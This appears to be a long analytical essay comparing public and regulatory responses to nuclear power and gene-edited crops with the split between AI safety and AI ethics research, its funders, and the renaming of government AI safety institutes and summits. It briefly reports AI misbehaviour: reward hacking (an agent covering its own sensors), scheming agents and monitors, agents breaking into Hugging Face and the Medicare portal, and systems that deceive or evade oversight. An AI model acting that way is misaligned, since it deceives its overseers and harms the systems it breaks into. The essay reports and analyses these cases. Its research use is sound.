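Data centres have added to that worry. By March 2025 Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had promised to help expand nuclear power, partly to supply AI. Jones (2026) reports in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre near them, while 53 per cent would oppose a nuclear plant.

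The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan apparently made Americans more reluctant to build reactors without turning most of them against nuclear power. In surveys that Innovation News Network describes, support for building new American reactors fell below 50 per cent after the accident and stayed there for nearly a decade. But in Gallup's polls, supporters of nuclear energy continued to outnumber opponents until 2015.

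Policy doesn't always follow public opinion. In 1983 Wisconsin set conditions on new reactors that amounted to a ban. The legislature repealed it in 2016, five years after Fukushima and in the one year when Gallup found a national majority against nuclear power. *No conflict, no coverage* (2018) examined 451 articles from the state's newspapers and found that the sources and framing came overwhelmingly from professional communicators, who presented the repeal as progress. Editors had thought the matter hardly controversial. The general counsel of Clean Wisconsin, an environmental group that opposed the repeal, attributed the defeat to the new membership of the legislature and "the lack of organized opposition", and did not mention anyone changing their mind.

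### Testing the plant or testing the method

Genetically modified crops divided governments more than nuclear power did, because the United States and the EU regulated them on different grounds. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough, and that officials should judge a modified organism by its properties. In 1990 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, passed a law specifically for genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which required anyone releasing one to get permission because of how it had been made. Lawmakers working on the EU AI Act later faced a similar choice between regulating a system's uses and regulating the powerful model underneath.

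This choice affected, for example, how regulators in the United States tested a soybean that survives weedkiller. The Food and Drug Administration compared the bean with ordinary soya and asked about new toxins and allergens. The Department of Agriculture asked whether the plant could become a pest, and the Environmental Protection Agency assessed the weedkiller. No agency was mainly responsible for asking what would happen when farmers sprayed the same chemical over vast areas every year. Weeds resistant to the chemical later spread across American farmland.

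European law was better suited to that question, especially after a 2001 revision made applicants consider indirect and long-term effects. Britain ran trials on more than 200 fields to see how weedkiller-tolerant crops affected wild plants and insects. Researchers reported in 2003 that the modified beet and spring oilseed rape left fewer weeds and seeds for wildlife than ordinary varieties, while modified maize left more. These differences came from how farmers used weedkiller on each crop, not from the inserted genes.

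The European approach also had a gap. Plant breeders had long used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the law exempted those methods. A breeder could use them to make a weedkiller-tolerant plant and avoid the tests, even though farmers would spray it as heavily as a genetically modified one.

The United States reached something like a settlement on genetically modified crops without persuading the public. Modified varieties came to cover more than 90 per cent of the country's maize and soya fields. Yet in a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 57 per cent of American adults said modified food was generally unsafe to eat, while 88 per cent of the scientists surveyed thought it safe. American law also considered how a crop was made as well as the finished product, since the Department of Agriculture's rules depended partly on whether a breeder had used DNA from a plant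 pest. In December 2024 a federal court threw out the department's attempt to exempt many gene-edited plants.

### Three interventions that did not end the argument

Genetically modified soya reached European ports in 1996, the year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. Europeans had just seen officials proved wrong about the safety of beef. From October 1998 the EU stopped approving new modified crops, although no law required it to. Five governments declared in 1999 that they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and traceability, and approvals resumed only in 2004.

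The United States, Canada and Argentina brought the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules on food safety measures favoured their case. Those rules require governments to base restrictions on a risk assessment and to avoid undue delay in approvals. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had caused undue delay and that six member states had not based their own bans on proper risk assessments. The panel expressly declined to decide whether modified food was safe.

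Winning at the WTO gained the exporters very little. European shops still avoided labelled products, and in 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. More than half did. Governments could then state their other objections openly, which avoided the WTO's question. The EU kept importing large amounts of modified soya for animal feed.

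In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether the old exemption for plants bred by mutation covered newer methods, including gene editing. The case arose from French farmers' objections to weedkiller-tolerant plants that breeders had produced by mutation. The court ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. A plant with a small edited change therefore needed full approval, even if the same change would have been exempt when caused by radiation.

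Both sides could call this absurd. Breeders said identical plants should have identical rules, and opponents could reply that nobody had tested the older plants properly.

### The law of 2026

The ruling led EU governments to ask the European Commission for a study, and in 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law. Parliament adopted it on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *NGT update*. The Council of the European Union's *Adoption of Legislative Acts Following the European Parliament's Second Reading* (2026) records that Parliament did not amend the governments' text. The law, Regulation 2026/1388, came into force on 16 July and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GMO rules cover these plants, according to the European Commission.

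The law covers two "new genomic techniques". Targeted mutagenesis changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis adds DNA from a plant with which it could breed. European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes two categories:

- Category 1 plants have changes that nature or conventional breeding could also produce. Once officials have verified this, breeders can treat them like any other plant. Their seeds need a label, but the food does not.
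- Category 2 plants have more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation, traceability and GMO labels.

Officials will assess how closely the DNA of a plant in the first category resembles what conventional breeding could have produced. If it is close enough, they will not require a GMO risk assessment. Supporters think this is sensible because the method used to make a plant doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. Opponents think the rule tests for similarity even though the public was concerned about harm.

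A plant's final genetic make-up only partly decides how the EU now regulates it. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) calls the reform a decisive shift towards the model that Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had promoted for more than a decade, and Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, likewise says that the final make-up is now the deciding factor. But a breeder must have used one of the two listed techniques to qualify, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Plants with genes from unrelated species remain under the old law. So do gene-edited animals and microbes, an exclusion that *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) counts among the reform's limitations.

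Lawmakers also kept plants that tolerate weedkiller or make their own insecticide out of the first category. Most of the modified crops that Europeans fought over in the 1990s had those traits, so the reform's supporters avoided a vote on the old dispute.

Public concern had meanwhile become less intense, though it is hard to say by how much. In the EU's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 66 per cent of people said that genetically modified ingredients in food worried them. In 2019, only 27 per cent listed them among their main concerns about food. People were asked about each hazard separately in 2010 but could pick at most five in 2019, so the comparison exaggerates the decline. Only about a fifth of people in the 2019 survey had heard of gene editing, and 4 per cent named it as a concern, so the technology reached Parliament before most voters had formed a view of it.

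### Were opponents persuaded or bypassed?

New evidence about safety does not seem to have persuaded opponents in Europe. If it had, they would have had good reason to relax the rules on older modified crops too, since people have eaten those for thirty years. But *Review 606*, from the anti-GMO campaign group GMWatch, notes that the industry has failed to loosen the restrictions on existing GMOs. It says the industry has gained ground since Britain's vote to leave the EU and the rise of the far right. That explanation flatters the losing side, but it agrees with the industry's own account that opponents have not changed their minds. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* reports that a coalition of breeders, farmers and food companies is challenging the law, and it still warns of harm to health and the environment.

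Beliefs about nuclear power have moved further. ecoAmerica found that worries about health, safety and waste had generally eased since 2018, and opposition to a local plant has fallen by ten points since 2001. Gallup's main measure of support rose by 12 points between 2019 and 2025. Most of that rise must have come from people who changed their answer rather than from a new generation that doesn't remember Chernobyl, because only about a tenth of the adult population was new in that period. Gallup did find an age gap in 2026, when 50 per cent of adults under 35 said they would accept a plant nearby, against 39 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

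The reason their answers changed is less clear. In a 2025 survey, Bisconti showed people a graph of how much of the time different kinds of power station run at full output, with nuclear plants far ahead. Strong support rose at once from 29 to 44 per cent, and opposition fell from 28 to 15. In 2026, eight written messages, four of them about safety, raised strong support only from 30 to 33 per cent. Neither test measured whether the effect lasted. The results suggest that people without a firm opinion respond to a benefit they hadn't considered, which is different from convincing a committed opponent that reactors are safe.

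Committed opponents sometimes change sides. Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer who had destroyed trial crops in the 1990s, publicly apologised in 2013 and came to support nuclear power. But such conversions don't necessarily bring the two sides closer to agreement. *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, published in The New Atlantis, reports that Lynas has since described opposition to nuclear power as rooted in "conspiratorial thinking", and it lists other advocates who still blame their opponents' irrational fears.

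Supporters of both technologies have borrowed vocabulary from environmentalists. Petre (2026), writing for the liberal Renew Europe group in *Parliament gives final green light to new genomic techniques legislation*, promises crops that withstand drought and need less pesticide. People who promote reactors call them clean energy. Opponents of gene editing now talk a good deal about patents, labels and corporate control, complaints that would stand even if every plant were safe. But the two sides still disagree about what to call the plants. The Commission speaks of "new genomic techniques", while Friends of the Earth Europe (2026) calls them *New GMOs* in its title.

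Agreement on policy has gone furthest over American nuclear power, which people support for different reasons. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 52 per cent of Republicans and 42 per cent of Democrats wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the smallest gap between the parties for any energy source. The parties were much further apart in 2025 on whether they favoured nuclear energy at all, with 74 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats in favour. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the recent rise in the share who favour it, so climate-minded Democrats cannot be the main cause.

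A new need for more electricity seems to best explain the revival of American support for nuclear power, helped by the fact that opponents had stopped organising. Such support could weaken if power became cheap again, as it did around 2016. Support also does not guarantee construction. Nisbet reports that by 2007, when politicians were promoting nuclear power as a route to energy independence, utilities had applied to build more than 20 reactors. Only two from that wave opened, in 2023 and 2024, both late and far over budget.

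In Europe a new technique mattered more, because it let governments create a new category without changing the old one. Opponents have now turned to the courts. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that two challenges to the law appeared on the EU courts' website on 23 September 2026, one from the Slovak government and the other from German organic breeders and their allies. The Commission has until July 2028 to write the detailed rules for deciding which plants belong in the first category.

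## Do these narratives decide which AI risks are studied and paid for?

Most research on catastrophic AI risk is called "AI safety", and most research on present harms is called "AI ethics". At ten leading conferences, safety grew from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Meanwhile, a few philanthropists who fear a catastrophe have begun to spend very large sums on research into AI risk.

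The cautionary narrative seems to have determined where much of that philanthropic money went. It has had less effect on what researchers publish, which depends more on what they can test and what AI companies need.

### Two groups of authors

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, and 609 used both.

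Among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of co-authorships joined two people from the same field. The share would be about half if two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random.

The fields are less separate than that figure suggests, because 51 per cent of these authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. But they seem to have assigned authors with mixed records to one side or the other, so some of the "safety" authors have also published on ethics. Otherwise they could have found no collaborations across the two sides, since a shared paper would give at least one of its authors a mixed record.

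Their other measures show a modest gap. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because 1 per cent of authors account for 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two. But that figure was still 53 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the few prolific authors who connect any network of this kind, not from the division between safety and ethics.

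*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the complaints that divide AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Ethics researchers accuse safety researchers of drawing money, talent and official attention away from harms that are already happening. Some safety researchers deny that this imbalance exists and complain that ethics researchers dismiss the risk of catastrophe without a sound argument.

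### How much safety research is about catastrophe?

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. It classed 34 papers from 2020 as safety papers, and 1,282 from 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but the conferences grew so fast that ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total. When a second model disagreed with the first, one of the researchers read the abstract and sided with the first in only 73 per cent of cases. But such errors are very unlikely to explain a 38-fold rise in safety papers.

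Silva and Oduro defined safety research narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Even so, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming by AI systems, methods of controlling them, tests for dangerous abilities or biological weapons. Three subjects made up 72 per cent of the total:

- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model
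- red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses
- alignment training, which means training a model to behave as its developers want

The count of 28 understates how much research is motivated by fear of a catastrophe. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main topic, but someone may study how models work internally because they expect models to deceive people. Much of this work also never reaches a conference. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities.

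In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also found that most safety research deals with current systems. They searched two academic databases in November 2023 for AI papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from eleven influential papers. They screened 2,783 candidates and kept 383. The largest group of papers was about noisy or unusual data, which can make a system fail. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, such as agents that resist correction, and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

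Their search would include work on getting a program to recognise blurred photographs, even if the engineer behind it had never thought about superintelligence. Silva and Oduro put that kind of work in a separate category. The two studies therefore differ on the size of the field, but both suggest that work on catastrophe is a small part of what safety researchers publish in academic outlets.

Present harms to people are also a small part of safety research. Only 11 per cent of the abstracts that Silva and Oduro classed as safety mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts. No safety abstract names Black communities, while 77 ethics abstracts do. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this contrast comes partly from their definitions, because they told the model to classify most work on social bias as ethics. So they also checked the words that researchers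 used, regardless of category. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety.

### How a story becomes a research topic

Researchers can't run experiments on the end of the world, so someone had to turn the cautionary narrative into problems small enough to study before it could lead to conference papers. Roytburg and Miller credit much of this to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that destroys the world while making paperclips became an example of "negative side effects", which the paper listed as a technical problem. Yudkowsky's machines that pursue their goals by deceit correspond to "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

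In a well-known example of reward hacking, a simulated agent had to water tomatoes. Its designers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Someone who thinks worrying about extinction is silly can still find this problem interesting and try to fix it. The managers Kaplan studied at CommCorp recast their projects in a similar way to win over colleagues. This helps explain how the field could grow so much without everyone in it accepting the extinction narrative.

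*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how the field recruits and keeps its members. It describes four activities that support one another: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. It gives the hypothetical example of a student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models to make them safer. At each stage the student meets people who think the same risks matter.

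Grants now make that path easier to follow. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of them that year, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people who want to change careers to work full-time on AI safety or preventing biological threats.

Funders also choose topics before anyone applies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and gave eleven groups more than $5 million, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) goes further by inviting people to found whole organisations and listing those it would like to exist. Manifund reports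 that the project can give a single organisation more than $200 million and that it automatically screens out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

Benchmarks, which are standard tests that give a model a score, affect the agenda less visibly. About 94 per cent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's sample relied on automatic measurements, and only about 1 per cent studied people. Leading AI companies publish policies that list the dangerous abilities that would make them add safeguards or stop. Most of these policies cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although Nvidia and Cohere also include discrimination. A company with such a policy needs tests for those abilities, so a researcher who designs one has an interested audience and perhaps a future employer. Harms that take months of interviews to study are harder to turn into benchmarks.

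Critics can change the agenda as well. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety researchers took up governance and the wider systems around a model after critics complained that their approach was too technical.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also advises other donors, who accounted for more than $200 million in 2025 across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

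The best-known counterpart among funders concerned with present harms is Humanity AI. Ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, announced this coalition in October 2025 and pledged $500 million over five years. Coefficient also has a smaller programme, described in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The table lists these funding sources and others from Manifund's bulletin.

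| Source | Declared purpose | Latest figure | What it omits or may count twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $351m in 2025; over $1bn expected in 2026 | Counts commitments, some of which cover several years; may leave out grants for AI policy |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advanced AI, mainly through advice to wealthy donors | Over $60m in 2025 | Other funders may report the same gifts |
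| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly reducing the risk of extinction from AI | $34m in 2025; $63m in the main round of 2026 | Moskovitz provides $29m of the 2026 money |
| OpenAI Foundation | Model safety, defence against biological and cyber threats, and AI's effects on young people | Over $130m in grants it was finalising in June 2026 | It had published no list of recipients by November |
| Humanity AI | AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security | $500m pledged over five years | Pays for more than research; some of the money may not be new |
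| Coefficient Giving, health and wellbeing | AI's effects on health, especially in poorer countries | $10–30m in 2026 | Covers policy and practical projects as well as research |
| Alignment Project (UK) | Research on alignment | Over £27m | Includes money from companies and charities |
| AI Forge (US) | Interpretability, control and robustness | About $1.5m for each award | Gives no programme total |
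| Nvidia | Safety and security of AI agents, in Britain | $250m over five years | Consists of computing time, not cash |
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety research outside the companies | Over $10m since 2023 | Leaves out the companies' own safety teams |

The figures in the second-to-last column can't be meaningfully added together because the rows mix pledges, commitments and computing time, and cover different periods. The British project is a pooled fund whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities, so its total is not all public money. The government rows also leave out the running costs of state testing institutes, whose remits have since changed.

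Manifund's own estimates for philanthropic funders, about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, are easier to compare. Both sums count some gifts twice, because funders give to one another, and the 2026 estimate depends partly on targets that funders may miss. Still, the money has probably more than doubled in a year. Some of it goes to causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates, for example, that 86 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI in 2025.

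Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. This comparison makes philanthropy look very one-sided, but it is a poor guide to the two fields' total funding. The table would leave out, for example, a university salary or general research council grant that supports a professor studying bias in hiring software. It also leaves out AI companies' spending on their in-house teams, which do much of the work on red-teaming and alignment training.

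### Did the story, the technology or the wealth come first?

Silva and Oduro's count of safety research papers rose from 160 to 580 between 2023 and 2024. The letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction had both appeared in the first half of 2023, so the timing fits the idea that the cautionary narrative changed the agenda. The rise also followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Millions of people were soon using chatbots, and many enjoyed tricking them into saying things they weren't supposed to say, which may also have prompted more research.

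The papers' topics point more towards chatbots as the cause. Silva and Oduro found that safety researchers moved from understanding models to attacking and restraining language models. If fear of extinction had been the main cause, we might expect many papers on scheming or biological weapons. Companies, however, urgently needed to stop their products from giving dangerous or embarrassing answers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found that the broader kind of safety research had been growing since 2016, well before extinction became front-page news.

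New models can't be the whole explanation. The same chatbots raised questions about bias, privacy and the people who label the data, yet ethics research did not increase its share of conference papers. Part of the reason may be that companies wanted help with safety more than help with ethics. Their language had also been changing. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that the three OpenAI publications with the most references to "ethics" date from 2018 to 2020. In texts for a wider audience, the company mostly talked about safety instead. Conference papers alone can't show whether researchers were following the companies, the narrative or each other.

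Scientists in both AI and nanotechnology published mainly on the dangers they could already study. AI researchers can attack today's models but cannot experiment on a superintelligence, just as toxicologists could test nanoparticles but not self-replicating machines. Unlike the fear of superintelligence, the speculative fear of self-replicating machines never attracted a rich funder.

Coefficient's largest funding increases came in 2025 and 2026, too late to have caused the earlier jump in papers. Money from other donors may have helped. In 2022 the Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made grants to many people and projects in the field. It closed when FTX went bankrupt later that year, but Ahmed and colleagues report that the community carried on. That suggests its members' beliefs did not depend on a single donor, although other donors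 were still giving.

The recent surge in giving also owes much to the AI industry's success. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). His projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, and Anthropic has now done so. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026), Manifund's founder asks what would happen to the field if AI companies lost most of their value. He suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hold much of their wealth in AI.

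Wealth explains how much these donors can give, but not why they choose AI safety over other causes. Their other spending provides a rough test. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient and its main donors had promised $4.5 billion over three years for global health, including $1 billion in 2026. They are therefore spending about as much this year on people who are ill now as on AI safety. Yet nearly all their AI spending goes towards preventing catastrophe, and the programme on health and wellbeing gets at most $30 million.

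These donors may well care about present suffering and believe that money spent on mosquito nets does more good than the same amount spent studying biased software. But that is a judgement about which of AI's dangers deserve money, and it follows the cautionary narrative closely. The framing seems to have influenced what they fund in a way that their wealth cannot explain.

### Does the money buy conclusions?

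A funder can influence a field by choosing people who already share its view, so critics of this funding seldom need to claim that anyone pays for a particular result. If only people who expect a catastrophe can make a career of studying AI risk, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Funders select in this way, and Project Tailwind's filter is an explicit example. Few people make these choices. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, says a new member of Coefficient's AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Some funders also try to affect how people talk about AI. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley organisation close to the safety movement is paying for news coverage. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds says it won't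 recommend work likely to "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse".

Stan raises a different worry, about who inspects the companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. Coefficient funds one of them, Redwood Research. If inspectors depend on philanthropists whose wealth is in AI shares, a fall in share prices could leave fewer people to check the companies. Inspectors might also hesitate to publish findings that would cause such a fall. This would push them to play down dangers, whereas donors who fear a catastrophe would reward them for finding them. The two pressures may partly cancel out, though that can't be counted on.

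Some funders have rules that reduce financial conflicts of interest. When Coefficient invests in AI companies, it normally arranges for the shares to go to charity, as Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes. The Astralis Foundation, a newer funder, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. These rules don't limit the influence of a funder's beliefs, so a foundation with no shares at all could still fund only people who agree with it.

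Some evidence also suggests that safety funders tolerate criticism. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, pays for AI safety research and was the main supporter of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's paper, which argues that people associate safety too closely with existential risk. One grant doesn't prove much, especially from a funder that also supports faster AI progress. A better test would compare what grantees and other researchers conclude from the same experiment.

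Funders can say they are following the evidence. They were paying for research on loss of control well before an AI agent broke into the Medicare portal, which now looks like foresight. But one break-in is far less serious than a catastrophe, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the argument that connects the two. Like MIRI's case, the argument relies on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but says this doesn't show how far a system would go to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values other people and the law.

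He argues that establishing the danger requires showing that AI systems would care so little about people that they would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the usual examples, including the agent with the bucket, come from programs too simple to show this. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence. The agent in the Medicare case could probably have explained why people shouldn't break into government websites, and a model that answers an ethical question well may still behave badly when it has a task to finish.

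Funders don't need proof, since even a small chance of extinction might justify spending $1 billion a year. The evidence alone therefore doesn't settle how to divide the money, and funders who agree on every fact could still pay for different research because their values differ. Bristow and colleagues trace part of the dispute to values. Safety researchers tend to seek the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

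Supporters of safety funding also point out that the work can reduce present harms. Roytburg and Miller note that interpretability tools could help auditors find bias inside a model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a definition under which any project that aims to reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. Ethics would then not be a separate field that safety could deprive of funding. But they find that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work.

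Red-teaming and alignment training help people who use chatbots today, even if a paper's abstract doesn't mention them. But techniques designed as safety measures can also harm some users. Silva and Oduro point to several papers showing that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented these findings as ethics research, so a funder who read only safety papers could easily have missed them.

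## What changed when governments' AI safety bodies and summits were renamed?

Governments have also had to decide whether biased software is a safety problem. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. That June the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Summit hosts had already begun dropping "safety" from the name of the international AI summits. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, but France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one the AI Impact Summit.

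Governments stopped mentioning catastrophe in their joint declarations, but the British institute kept studying how AI might cause one. The topic of bias disappeared from both the declarations and the institute's research agenda.

### Britain takes up the cautionary narrative

In March 2023, British ministers planned to leave AI mostly to existing regulators. By November, they had hosted a summit on its most extreme dangers and founded an institute to study them. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) finds that this change was a response to a perceived crisis. After companies released powerful chatbots, people began to talk of "existential threats", and policymakers came to see AI as a danger to humanity as a whole.

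The timing is consistent with the alarming story about AI having influenced ministers, but it can't show whether the story mattered more than the technology itself, because ministers encountered both at almost the same time. They announced the taskforce that became the institute in April 2023, weeks after the open letter calling for a pause and only a few months after ChatGPT's release. In the institute's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called that release "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

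The choice of dangers is better evidence for Cheung's view. The same chatbots gave biased answers and made things up, and a government worried mainly about those faults could have strengthened consumer protection. Donelan instead quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who thought it sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Twenty years earlier, an American congressman had set aside the more speculative fears about nanotechnology as "science fiction".

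Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, challenged this emphasis in a speech in London during the summit. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, quotes her example of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs: "is that not existential for her?" Wang interprets this as asking whose safety the summit was about. Harris wanted "safety" to cover harm to particular people as well as possible threats to everyone. That broader meaning would have given the present-harms camp grounds to ask the new institutes to work on its concerns.

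Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object" because groups that define it differently can still work on it together. People worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination would have less in common at an institute for AI security than at one for AI safety.

### What the declarations left out

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They worried most that people might misuse or fail to control the most capable models. They also called bias, fairness and privacy "critically important", but their plan for further work covered only the risks of the most advanced AI, which gives Harris's argument some support.

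| Summit | Risks in the texts | Notable omissions | Who did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, loss of control, disinformation, bias, loss of privacy | AI's own energy use, market concentration | None of the countries present |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, systems that evade human oversight, AI's energy use | Bias, market concentration | China |
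| Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access, market concentration, energy use, effects on work, unreliable information | Weapons, loss of control, bias | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unequal access, energy use, unspecified "security aspects" | Weapons, loss of control, bias, market concentration | No leading AI power |

The Seoul texts, collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), are the most specific about catastrophe. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU described systems that might deceive people, evade safeguards or copy themselves without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. They did not mention bias, which Britain removed from its institute's remit nine months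 later.

The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. In it, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). In the same paragraph, the only AI risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to reliable information. Elsewhere they wrote about jobs, energy and the danger that a few companies would dominate the market. These concerns were closer to the present-harms agenda than to the accelerationist one, even though "action" had replaced "safety" in the summit's name.

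Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign, and that a spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. According to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, the British government also thought the text lacked "practical clarity". British officials also complained that it did too little about national security. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, had used his speech at the summit to move the conversation from safety to opportunity. Britain may therefore have refused because it wanted the text to say more about some dangers, and the United States because it wanted less talk of danger altogether.

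A year later both of them endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026), and the signatories mostly "take note" of platforms and principles that they are free to ignore. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* finds the American endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. But such a text is easy to sign, and the head of the American delegation told the same meeting that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, so the endorsement is weak evidence that American officials had changed their minds.

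That speaker was Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. He approved of the summits' new names but doubted that the changes were "much more than cosmetic". Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, objected that international meetings still had "a general atmosphere of fear". He warned that fear could lead people to abandon AI, as he believed it had with nuclear power. He also said that focusing on speculative risks helps established firms and shuts out poorer countries. Yet he named a lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to AI use in America, and wanted a national policy to protect children and workers.

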